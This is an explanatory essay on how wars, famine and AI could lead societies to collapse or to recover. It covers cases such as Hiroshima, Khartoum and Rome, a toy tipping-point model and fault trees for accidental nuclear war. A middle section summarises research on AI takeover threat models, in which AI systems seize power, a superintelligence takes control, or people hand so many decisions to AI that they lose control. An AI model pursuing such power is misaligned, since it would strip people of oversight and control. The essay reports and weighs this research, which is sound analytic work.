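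Whether refugees spread war seems to depend more on armed groups and the host government than on the number of refugees. Zaire and Tanzania each took in hundreds of thousands of Rwandans after the 1994 genocide. In Zaire, the defeated Rwandan army and militias controlled the camps and launched raids into Rwanda, which invaded Zaire in 1996. Sarah Lischer argues in *Dangerous Sanctuaries* (2005) that Tanzania avoided such a war partly because its government was more willing and able to police the camps.

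South Sudan shows how hard it can be to isolate one cause. Movements there more than tripled in 2025, to nearly 864,000. IDMC says people arriving from abroad, mainly from Sudan, increased the pressure. It also lists disputes over land, the spread of weapons, splits among armed groups and a damaged economy.

All this evidence comes from times when host countries could buy food abroad and receive aid. Hosts might be much less welcoming if each new arrival meant less food for their own children.

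### A smaller city, a smaller country and a smaller world

A city can lose most of its people while its country loses almost none. The same equation applies to any area over any period:

population change = births − deaths + arrivals − departures

Suppose a city of 1 million people is in a country of 20 million. A war drives 600,000 of the city's residents to other parts of the country and kills another 20,000. This example leaves out births and ordinary deaths.

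1. The city loses 600,000 + 20,000 = 620,000 people, or 62 per cent.
2. The 600,000 are still in the country, so the country loses only the 20,000 who died, or 0.1 per cent.
3. The world also loses 20,000 people, or about 0.0002 per cent.

If 200,000 of those who fled crossed the border, the country would lose 220,000 people, or 1.1 per cent. The losses for the city and the world would not change.

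Ordinary births could hide the loss in the country's population total. In the first version of the example, a country with 600,000 births and 160,000 ordinary deaths in a year would still grow by 420,000 people, even as one of its main cities emptied.

A country can have many displaced people without a similar fall in its total population, as in Sudan. The 8.6 million people displaced within the country in October 2026 still count towards its total. About 4.7 million people have crossed into neighbouring countries since April 2023 and about 1 million have come back, a net loss of roughly 7 per cent of a pre-war population of around 50 million. The total population may have fallen by much less, because Sudan has also had many births since then.

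Ukraine has lost a much larger share. In October 2024 the UN Population Fund estimated that the country's population had fallen by about 8 million since the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022. Most of that loss came from people leaving for other countries, which does not reduce the world's population.

World population can fall only if deaths exceed births, because migration doesn't change the total. It currently grows by about 70 million people a year, so to make it shrink, a disaster would have to kill more than that in a year or prevent a great many births. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 to 85 million people over six years, yet the world had more people in 1950 than in 1940. Of the dangers described so far, only a very severe pandemic or a famine after a large nuclear war could plausibly cause a big fall.

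### Japanese cities after the bombing

Cities can recover from severe destruction. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) tested this in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, using population data for 303 Japanese cities. American bombing had destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted, and some of these cities had lost half their people to death or flight. Davis and Weinstein compared them with cities that had hardly been damaged.

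Davis and Weinstein asked whether the cities that lost most during the war grew fastest after it. In simplified form, they estimated:

growth from 1947 to 1960 = *a* + *b* × growth from 1940 to 1947

Here *a* is the growth shared by all the cities. If *b* were 0, a city that shrank in the war would afterwards grow at the same rate as the others and never catch up. If *b* were −1, its later growth would fully cancel the loss. Cities could also have shrunk for reasons other than bombing, so the researchers used deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the population loss caused by bombing. They also allowed for government spending on reconstruction.

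The estimate of *b* was very close to −1, which means that a typical bombed city had returned to its former place among Japan's cities within about 15 years.

Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their populations after the atomic bombs. Hiroshima's population fell from about 344,000 in 1940 to 137,000 in November 1945, but had passed its 1940 level by 1955. The city took until about 1975 to return to its pre-war growth trend, because that trend kept rising. Nagasaki was back on its own trend by about 1960.

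The study compared bombed cities with other Japanese cities, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a whole country is ruined. The bombing killed several hundred thousand people out of more than 70 million. Many city dwellers had moved to the countryside and survived. Japan kept a working government under American occupation, and the United States sent food. Railways and undamaged towns could supply the burned areas.

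The political and economic system may also affect recovery. Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm repeated the analysis for Germany in *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II and its Impact on City Growth* (2004). They found that the bombing had a temporary effect on city size in the west but an apparently lasting one in the east, and thought the most likely reason was the difference between the two post-war economic systems.

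### People return to Khartoum

People have been returning to Khartoum since the army recaptured the Sudanese capital in 2025, but much of the city still does not function. Reuters' *Sudanese return home to a capital unready to welcome them* (2026) puts the number who left at 5 million, while UN News (2025) reports an estimate of nearly 3.8 million for the Khartoum region. Almost all of the population loss came from people fleeing. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that about 61,000 people died in Khartoum state, from all causes, in the first 14 months of the war.

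By October 2026, IOM had counted about 2.9 million people who had returned to the state. That is 58 per cent of those who left if Reuters' figure is used, and 76 per cent if the lower figure is used. The return has been fast, as only about a quarter of the lower figure had come back by September 2025.

Some people return to a city before it has recovered. Across Sudan, 87 per cent of those who went back gave better security as the main reason. Others had run out of money or found life in displacement unbearable, according to Radio Tamazuj's *IOM*. Dunya News' *Sudanese return home to a capital unready to welcome them* (2026) reports that in July 2026 power was still mostly out in the capital and workers were going unpaid. At the end of August, residents were still describing power and water cuts and rising prices, according to Radio Dabanga's *Returnees Face Severe Challenges in Khartoum*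 (2026).

In IOM's survey, 92 per cent of returnee households across Sudan planned to stay where they were for the next six months, though that could change if fighting resumed or services did not improve. Khartoum's pre-war population might return long before its power grid, hospitals and jobs do, so a headcount alone would overstate the city's recovery.

A return can be a second displacement. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, nearly 3.6 million people returned to their home areas in 2025 because the armed group M23 forced camps around Goma to close. UNHCR reports that many went back to places where fighting continued. Such returns lower the count of displaced people without making people safer.

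### Rome stayed small for more than a thousand years

Rome may have had close to a million people in the second century CE, far more than the surrounding countryside could feed. The emperors shipped in grain from Egypt and North Africa and gave much of it away. When Constantinople became an imperial capital in the fourth century, Egypt's grain went there instead, which left Rome more dependent on North Africa.

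The Goths sacked Rome in 410, but people soon came back, and by 414 the official in charge of the city was reporting that the grain ration was too small for their numbers. The city's population could recover from the violence because food was still arriving from Africa.

In 439 the Vandals captured Carthage, the main port for African grain, depriving Rome of much of its food supply and the western empire of one of its richest sources of tax. In the following century, a long war between the Goths and the eastern empire ruined much of Italy. The Goths cut Rome's aqueducts while besieging the city in 537, and in 546 their king Totila drove out most of the people who were left.

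Most historians' estimates put Rome's population in the later sixth century in the tens of thousands. A census in 1526–27 counted about 55,000 people, and the city did not reach a million again until the 1930s. Rome was never abandoned, and the popes made it important again, but for centuries it had no empire to pay for a huge population.

### Why some cities recover

The table compares the three cities on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

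| | Hiroshima | Khartoum | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving people | Most residents, and tens of millions of other Japanese | The great majority of those who fled | Far fewer, as Italy's population also fell |
| Functioning state | National government under occupation | A government still at war elsewhere | The western empire broke up |
| Outside supply | Undamaged regions and American food | Trade and underfunded aid | African grain and taxes lost |
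| Result | Back to its 1940 size by 1955 | More than half returned, few working services | Under 100,000 people for about a thousand years |

A city needs survivors to recover, but they must also have a reason to live there rather than elsewhere, such as work, property or family. A functioning state can clear rubble, protect owners' claims to their land and stop further attacks. The city also needs supplies from outside, because it cannot grow its own food while it rebuilds.

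Three cities are too few to show which condition matters most, especially as the conditions affect each other. A government without outside supply soon runs out of money, and aid workers cannot reach a city without some security. Pripyat is one exception to the pattern. The Soviet Union evacuated all of its nearly 50,000 people after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. The evacuees, the state and the supplies all remained, but the site was contaminated, so the government built a new town elsewhere. Fallout could also leave some cities uninhabitable after a nuclear war, particularly where weapons exploded close to the ground.

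In a large nuclear war, all three conditions could fail in many cities at once. Hiroshima's builders could get timber, food and workers from the rest of Japan. If most large cities had burned and harvests had failed everywhere, each city would be competing with all the others for help.

### Slow decline through low birth rates

A population can also shrink without a disaster. In 2024, about 686,000 Japanese citizens were born and 1.6 million died, so the number of citizens fell by about 900,000, or 0.8 per cent, not counting migration. At that rate, a population takes almost 90 years to halve, whereas the city in the example above lost more than half its people in one war.

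Slow population decline leaves time to close schools, merge hospitals and replace workers with machines or immigrants. It also raises the average age, so fewer workers support each pensioner. A sudden disaster gives nobody time to adapt, and it may kill engineers, farmers and nurses faster than anyone can train new ones.

Single cities can also become almost empty this way. Yubari, a coal town in northern Japan, had about 117,000 people in 1960 and about 7,000 in 2020. The mines closed, young people left and fewer children were born. The town lost 94 per cent of its population, a larger share than Hiroshima lost, but this happened over 60 years in a rich country at peace.

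World population may eventually fall for the same reason. The UN projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly. Population decline alone could count as collapse under Diamond's definition if it became drastic and lasted, but not under Tainter's.

Low birth rates could still make it harder to recover from a sudden loss. A young, growing population can replace its losses within a generation, as many countries did after 1945. Ukraine already had more deaths than births before 2022, and many of those who have left since are women of childbearing age and their children. If they settle abroad, births are unlikely to make up for the loss even after the war ends.

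## Whether combined shocks lead to lasting collapse or to recovery

A bombed city can recover if the rest of its country still works. Recovery is much harder when a country's food supply, government and infrastructure all fail together. Some researchers call such a combination a "polycrisis", meaning crises that do more harm together than they would separately.

### How one disaster can feed another

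War, hunger and weak government can reinforce one another in a loop:

1. War destroys crops, roads and fertiliser plants, so people have less food.
2. Hungry people work less, and the government collects less tax.
3. The government can no longer pay its engineers, police and soldiers. Repairs stop, and some soldiers turn to looting.
4. Farms and factories produce even less without repairs.
5. A government that cannot control its own troops cannot promise its enemies a ceasefire, so the war goes on.

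The loop can break at any step. A government may get a loan or food aid, and hunger sometimes shortens a war. In 1918, food shortages and a naval mutiny helped bring down the German government and hastened the armistice.

The eastern Mediterranean may have gone through a loop like this between about 1200 and 1150 BC. Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite empire fell, while Egypt and Assyria, which traded with them and faced many of the same troubles, lost much of their power but survived. Historians blame some mixture of drought, famine, raids, earthquakes and lost trade, but disagree about which mattered most.

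### A simple model of a tipping point

A short equation shows how a society could fall too far to recover. Let F be its functioning capacity, from 0 (nothing works) to 1 (everything works):

dF/dt = rF(1 − F) − h

The left side is the change in F per year. On the right, r is the repair rate and h is the capacity that war, attacks or decay destroys each year. Repair is slow when F is near 0, because few working factories and crews remain to fix the rest, and when F is near 1, because little needs fixing.

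If r = 0.4 and h = 0.064, repair and losses balance at two levels, 0.2 and 0.8. The values of r and h are invented to illustrate a threshold.

| F after a shock | Repair per year | Loss per year | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.064 | F falls towards 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.064 | F rises towards 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.084 | 0.064 | F rises towards 0.8, passing 0.7 after about 13 years |
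| 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.064 | F stays at 0.2 until something disturbs it |
| 0.15 | 0.051 | 0.064 | F reaches zero in about 5 years |

Repair peaks at 0.1 a year, when F is 0.5. If h is more than 0.1, losses always exceed repair, so the society cannot recover from any starting level.

The time between shocks matters as well as their size. Suppose a shock cuts a society's F by 0.35, from 0.8 to 0.45. The society will recover if nothing else happens. But if a second shock of the same size comes less than about 2.8 years later, F drops below 0.2 and the society collapses. If the second shock comes after ten years, F has climbed back to 0.73, so it drops only to 0.38 and the society recovers again.

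Slow damage can also make a society fragile without looking very alarming. If h rises from 0.064 to 0.096, the level at which the society settles falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the collapse threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The margin between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, so a single shock of 0.35 would now cause collapse.

The threshold exists only because losses in the model stay the same however little capacity is left. If the society instead lost 8 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, the loss at F = 0.8 would still be 0.064, but it would shrink as F fell, and the society would recover to 0.8 from any level above zero. Real losses could behave either way. Losses from bombing shrink as targets run out, but a nuclear winter would be just as cold for a ruined country as for a working one. Nobody has measured r or h for a whole society, so the model cannot show whether a real tipping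 point exists.

### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

Some researchers worry that AI could weaken society gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper contrasts this with the "decisive" risk that writers on AI risk usually describe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly kills everyone or takes control.

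| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each doing local damage |
| Spread | Through almost every part of society at once | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Route to catastrophe | The system keeps gaining power and nothing checks it | Damage builds up faster than people can repair it |
| Proposed defence | Central control, as with nuclear materials | Many watchdogs that share their data |

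Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Because of fake recordings, few people trust the news. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

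The most doubtful part of this scenario is that the collapse could be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic supports only part of this argument, because it spread around the world in weeks but the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019.

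Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic, and proposes looking for early warning signs and testing the idea in simulations. Until somebody does so, the accumulative hypothesis describes how a collapse might happen but includes no estimate of how much damage would cause one.

Chin adopts a similar definition of accumulative AI risk but models a path in which people lose jobs to AI until they cannot afford basic necessities. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term only for harms that build up through people's repeated conversations with AI. These harms need not lead to a collapse.

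### The polycrisis argument

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument. Adam Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, breaks it into three premises:

1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

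Bales assumes that many governments and companies will continue to share power, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI agent will pursue a goal without limit. The argument's premises do not include a superintelligent machine.

The premise about separate harms is the easiest to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lost jobs and growing concentration of wealth and power. Some of these are already happening, though not all on a large scale. He deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

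For the premise about interaction, Bales argues that some harms would make society worse at dealing with the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, including coup attempts by ambitious people who feel shut out of power.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the powerful have less reason to fix the problems.
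- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong.

These are good reasons to expect some interaction, but they don't show how strong it would be. Suppose two harms would each do 1 unit of damage alone but 5 units together. That is a large interaction, but if an existential catastrophe takes 1,000 units, the total is still far too small to cause one. A reader can therefore accept the first two premises and reject the third.

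Bales suggests three routes to an existential catastrophe. A small group could use AI to gain lasting control of the world. Competing organisations could hand over so many decisions to AI that people lose control of society. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier in a society already in crisis. None of these routes requires a famine, and he mentions nuclear war and pandemics only in a footnote, as dangers that a weakened society might handle badly. His argument about interaction is therefore more relevant to collapse through war and hunger than his conclusion is.

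Bales calls all three routes speculative. He claims only that they are plausible enough to study further.

### How societies absorb shocks

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts such as Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes the damage worse. People might respond by striking, protesting or demanding new laws long before society broke down. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its stricter rules and stronger social security, may cope better with job losses than the United States.

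Ukraine's constant repairs to its power grid and the world's good harvest in 2026 provide some evidence for this view. But Ukraine had help from its neighbours, and in a worldwide disaster few countries would have anything to spare. The fertiliser shortage may also do more damage in 2027.

Bales accepts that harms can sometimes cancel out. A dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, for example, and AI might make governments more capable. He sets these possibilities aside to study how things could go badly wrong. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it cannot show how likely they are.

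Jedlička's criticism of Kasirzadeh goes slightly too far. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes partial recoveries, and Kasirzadeh discusses a point beyond which balancing feedback could no longer contain the damage. Their disagreement is about whether such a point exists and how close we are to it.

Resistance to AI, including protests, could slow down one crisis but start another. Jedlička expects that AI could divide societies into people who depend on it and people who have lost their jobs or freedom to it, and that the conflict between them might cause more upheaval than the technology itself. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break of this kind, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

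### Why past societies collapsed

Joseph Tainter, whose definition of collapse leaves out deaths, attributes it to the diminishing returns of complexity. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, canals and laws. Early additions usually help more than later ones, as when the first canal waters the best farmland and the tenth reaches only a stony hillside. Eventually the society spends so much on maintaining itself that it has little left to deal with a drought or an invasion. Some of its people may also decide the state is no longer worth what they pay for it.

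Rome is one of Tainter's main examples. Conquest brought in plunder at first, but the empire then had long borders to defend and few rich neighbours left to conquer. Emperors reduced the silver in their coins so they could pay their soldiers. The main silver coin was almost pure under Augustus but contained less than 5 per cent silver by about 270 CE.

Luke Kemp, who led the *Climate Endgame* paper, puts more of the blame on rulers. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he draws on databases covering hundreds of states and empires to argue that elites took more and more of the wealth and fought each other for status, which left the state poor, divided and easy to topple. He also argues that more democratic societies tend to last longer, and that many ordinary people were better off after an empire fell. His argument in an earlier chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, "Diminishing Returns on Extraction",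 is close to Tainter's. The main difference is that Tainter sees complexity as a way of solving problems, while Kemp thinks much of it served the people in charge.

Neither theory can predict when a society will collapse. Many very unequal societies with expensive governments survived for centuries. Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose during its first two centuries and then levelled off. But a state can end because a new dynasty takes over, without collapse in Tainter's sense.

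On Kemp's theory, AI would make societies more fragile if it greatly enriched a few people. Bales says something similar about inequality. The implications of Tainter's theory are less clear, because AI could either make government cheaper and so postpone the problem of falling returns, or become another expensive system that nobody can do without.

Both theories are also hard to apply to an industrial world. Most people in the Roman Empire farmed, and many could go on feeding themselves after the state collapsed. In rich countries today, only a few per cent of workers farm, and they depend on fuel and fertiliser from elsewhere. Past collapses were also regional. Tainter thought a single modern country could no longer collapse alone, because its neighbours would prop it up or take it over, so the next collapse would be worldwide. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse than earlier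 ones, partly because of nuclear weapons. On the other hand, industrial societies have modern medicine and can quickly ship grain from another continent, advantages that no ancient society had.

### Why collapse need not mean extinction

When F reaches zero in the model, institutions and infrastructure have stopped working, but people may still be alive. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez examined whether they would survive. She defined collapse as almost all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communications and government systems failing at once for more than six months.

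| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage and a severe change in climate | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and a temporary change in climate | "Fairly unlikely" |

Survivors could live on food and supplies left in shops and warehouses. Rodriguez thought that, in the mildest case, these would keep a smaller number of people alive for between one and ten years, giving them time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Many would not need to learn, because between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers.

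But learning to live off the land can be very difficult. More than 100 men on John Franklin's well-equipped expedition died in the Arctic in the 1840s, in a region where Inuit had lived for generations. Rodriguez cites this as a warning that fit, well-supplied people can starve if they lack local knowledge.

Her main reason for optimism is that survivors would live in many separate places. Suppose 8 million survivors are split into 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in only eight groups of a million, it is 0.99 to the power of 8, or 92 per cent. (Rodriguez doubts that a group of a million would really face such bad odds.)

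Rodriguez acknowledges that the groups' fates would not be fully independent. If a disease or a long winter had a 5 per cent chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5 per cent, however many groups there were.

Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She called her work a first step, and it leaves out the chance of a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation. But even the worst case in Xia's famine study would leave more than a billion people alive, so Rodriguez's threshold could be far too low and extinction would still be less likely than not.

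People in a ruined world would also find it harder to deal with later threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that people recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. But they also cite an estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year, which adds up to at most about 0.1 per cent over a 1,000-year recovery. The estimate is based on humanity's long past, so it may not fully account for the weaknesses of modern societies. Even so, survivors would probably be in more danger from each other than from natural threats.

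### Rebuilding an industrial society

Survivors of a collapse could rebuild using what was left behind. In a video summarising a chapter of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the channel A Happier World considers a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have tools, buildings, machines to copy and libraries to consult. They could also take steel and copper from ruins instead of smelting ore. The channel expects them to rebuild industry eventually, though it could take centuries.

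Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), also said in comments on the video's script that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but that neither can be ruled out. It is hard to judge the most extreme cases from history, because no known collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's people.

A lack of fuel could seriously hinder recovery. Britain's early factories ran on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since burned much of the world's easily accessible coal. Survivors could not reach deep seams or offshore oil without modern machinery, and at first they might struggle to make solar panels or wind turbines. But 80 million people would need far less fuel than 8 billion, and some countries still have coal near the surface. Survivors could also use charcoal, as some Brazilian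 ironworks do today. A coal shortage would probably slow recovery rather than prevent it.

Skills can disappear even when some records survive. Greek palace clerks used a script called Linear B, which vanished with the palaces around 1200 BC, and the Greeks did not write again for about four centuries. A rich country at peace can lose skills too. In the 2000s, the US nuclear weapons agency found that it no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left. The agency took years to work out the process again. Survivors of a collapse would have to do this for thousands of products, and many of the instructions would be on computers that no longer worked.

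AI could help preserve some of this knowledge. Some language models can run on a laptop without the internet, so a survivor with a solar panel could ask one how to build a pump or treat cholera. But the laptop would eventually break, and survivors might be unable to check the model's advice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says that institutions' dependence on AI can weaken protection against catastrophe in the first place.

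Further wars may be the hardest obstacle to recovery, because they could destroy what people had just rebuilt. A later government could inherit any nuclear weapons left over from the first war, though these would become less reliable without maintenance. Many contain tritium, half of which decays about every 12 years. Guns and explosives would remain usable for much longer, and survivors would have good reason to fight over farmland and fuel.

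None of these obstacles makes recovery impossible, which is what a collapse would have to do to become an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses this as a formula:

chance of an existential catastrophe by this route = *p* × (1 − *Q*)

Here *p* is the chance of the initial catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids permanent ruin after it. If *p* were 10 per cent and *Q* were 95 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe that leads to permanent ruin would be 0.5 per cent (again, the figures are invented). Someone who claims that a collapse would be existential must explain why people could never rebuild, even after a thousand years.

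Belfield thinks the more important question is what kind of ethics and politics a recovered world would have. People desperate for order might accept a dictator, who could use surviving AI and surveillance technology to stay in power. If the dictatorship could never be removed, the outcome might be an existential catastrophe by Bales's definition, even if the world regained its former population and industry.

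## Scenarios and failure chains as methods of assessment

AI has never caused a civilisation to collapse, so researchers cannot estimate the risk from how often it has happened. Instead, they work out how it could happen, mostly using written scenarios and two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. Some also ask experts and forecasters for a probability.

A scenario is a detailed account of one way that events could unfold. Examples include Kasirzadeh's story about 2040, in which a cyberattack on power grids leads to riots and wars, and the imaginary crises in which researchers test language models. Writing a scenario requires deciding who does what and in what order, which can expose a step that nobody had considered or that makes no sense. But a scenario does not by itself show how likely the events are.

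A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards to what would have to go wrong. Suppose a hospital loses power only if the grid and both backup generators fail. An AND gate joins these three failures because all of them must happen together. If either a storm or a cyberattack could bring down the grid, an OR gate joins those two causes because one is enough.

Under an AND gate, the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If each of two generators has a 1 per cent chance of not starting, the chance that neither starts is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. But if both are in a basement that has a 0.1 per cent chance of flooding, the chance of losing both is about 0.11 per cent, 11 times as high. Under an OR gate, small probabilities roughly add up.

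An event tree works forwards from a single event, such as the power cut, and splits wherever things could go more than one way. Staff might or might not move the patients in time, and the power might return in an hour or a week. The result is a list of possible endings whose probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

Engineers have used both kinds of tree to study nuclear power stations since the 1970s. They can count how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has similar records of how presidents act in a nuclear crisis. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman argues that these methods can estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened, but that applying them to nuclear deterrence is difficult and needs much more research.

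### A fault tree for nuclear war by mistake

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used a fault tree to estimate how likely the United States or Russia is to launch nuclear missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. They left out deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches. (The details here come from the June 2013 preprint, which differs from the journal version.)

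A false alarm has to pass through several stages in the American system before it can cause a war:

1. A satellite or radar picks up a possible missile, and officers hold a "Missile Display Conference" to check it.
2. If another kind of sensor agrees, they hold a "Threat Assessment Conference".
3. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president in a "Missile Attack Conference".
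4. The president decides whether to launch before the missiles arrive.

From 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 lowest-level conferences each year, but only six Threat Assessment Conferences in total. No false alarm is known to have reached an American president through these conferences. The closest case was in Russia in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American submarine missile and Russian leaders decided not to respond.

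For a single kind of alarm, the tree leads to this calculation:

mistaken launches per year = alarms per year × share that reach leaders × share that leaders answer by launching

If *x* is the expected number of mistaken launches a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*). Six serious alarms in seven years is about 0.86 a year. If 5 per cent of them reached the president, and presidents launched in one in ten of those cases (both figures are invented), there would be 0.0043 mistaken launches a year, or about one every 230 years.

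Barrett and colleagues did a separate calculation for periods of crisis, because leaders would then find an attack easier to believe. They also assumed that in a crisis an alarm from a single kind of sensor could reach the leaders if nobody explained it in time. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is

e^(−*w*/*y*)

where *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time it takes to explain an alarm. If officers need two minutes on average and have ten, the chance is about 0.7 per cent. If they have only five, it is about 8 per cent, some 12 times as high. The model therefore gives a lower risk if each country keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast, since their missiles would take longer to arrive.

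The table shows the median estimates for the annual chance of a mistaken launch.

| Policy | If leaders might launch at any time | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move them | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries do so | 0.5% | 0.1% |

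The comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages, which are extremely uncertain. The researchers gave the model a range for each input, drew 10,000 random combinations and calculated the risk for each. In the case where leaders might launch at any time, 90 per cent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent a year, a 350-fold range. The researchers advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

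The range is wide partly because the model needs probabilities for events that have never happened. For these, Barrett and colleagues first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the cases in which the event could have happened but did not. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). If the only case is the Norwegian rocket, the chance that leaders would launch next time is one in three, which seems far too high. The researchers accept that this part of their approach is weak.

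The historical record can't narrow the range much either. The researchers assumed that the warning systems had worked in roughly the same way since 1975. On that assumption, 37 years without a mistaken launch rules out an annual chance above about 8 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At the model's mean estimate of 2 per cent a year, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of getting through 37 years without one.

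Hellman had earlier made a similar estimate, putting the annual chance of nuclear war between the two countries from all causes at roughly 1 per cent. If both estimates were right, false alarms would account for nearly all of the danger and deliberate escalation for almost none, which is hard to believe.

The model does not include AI, but AI could affect several of its inputs. Fake data could cause more alarms, and officers who trust the software too much might pass more of them on. Software that explained an alarm in one minute instead of two would help as much as doubling the time available. Nobody has good figures for any of these effects, so a tree that included AI would show where to look for the added risk but not how large it is. A later RAND report on accidental nuclear conflict found that the United States did not appear to have a method it used consistently to assess that risk,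 even without AI.

### From nuclear war to collapse, with invented numbers

A mistaken launch would only be the start of a collapse. The following example continues the chain as an event tree. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that over the next ten years:

- a nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of happening;
- if it happens, there is a 30 per cent chance that cities burn on a large scale;
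- if they burn, there is a 50 per cent chance that harvests fail worldwide;
- if harvests fail, there is a 20 per cent chance of civilisational collapse.

| How it ends | Chance if there is a war | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Few cities burn | 70% | 3.5% |
| Many cities burn, but harvests mostly hold up | 15% | 0.75% |
| Harvests fail, but societies recover | 12% | 0.6% |
| Collapse | 3% | 0.15% |

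The chance of collapse is 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent. The chance of a worldwide harvest failure in the same tree is 0.75 per cent, five times as high. Such a failure could kill billions of people even if civilisation recovered, so a report that gave only the chance of collapse would leave out most of the danger.

If the chance of war would be 4 per cent in the same world without AI, the chance of collapse would be 0.12 per cent, so AI adds 0.03 percentage points of risk. This assumes that AI affects only the chance of war. If AI also helped governments share out food, and the chance of collapse after a harvest failure would be 25 per cent without it, then the total without AI would be 0.04 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.25, or 0.15 per cent. This is the same as the total with AI, so AI would add no risk overall.

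The added risk is also much harder to estimate than the total. An error of one percentage point in the chance of war without AI can double the added risk or reduce it to zero, and nobody can estimate the chance of a nuclear war that precisely.

As with the soot estimates, errors in the steps multiply. If all four inputs are half as large, the chance of collapse falls to about 0.009 per cent. If all four are twice as large, it rises to 2.4 per cent, which is 256 times the lower result. (Doubling the chance of a harvest failure brings that input to its maximum of 100 per cent.) The errors may not cancel out, because a pessimist may well choose high numbers at every step, and an optimist low ones.

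People also easily forget that the steps depend on one another. An expert asked about collapse after a worldwide harvest failure might think of a huge volcanic eruption, which would leave most ports, banks and power stations intact, and estimate the probability at 20 per cent. A nuclear war would destroy many of these. If the right answer in that case was 50 per cent, the overall probability would be 0.38 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent.

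Finally, 0.15 per cent is the chance of collapse by only one route. Suppose a pandemic had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing collapse and an attack on infrastructure had a 0.1 per cent chance. If the three routes were independent, the chance of collapse by at least one of them would be about 0.45 per cent, three times the original figure.

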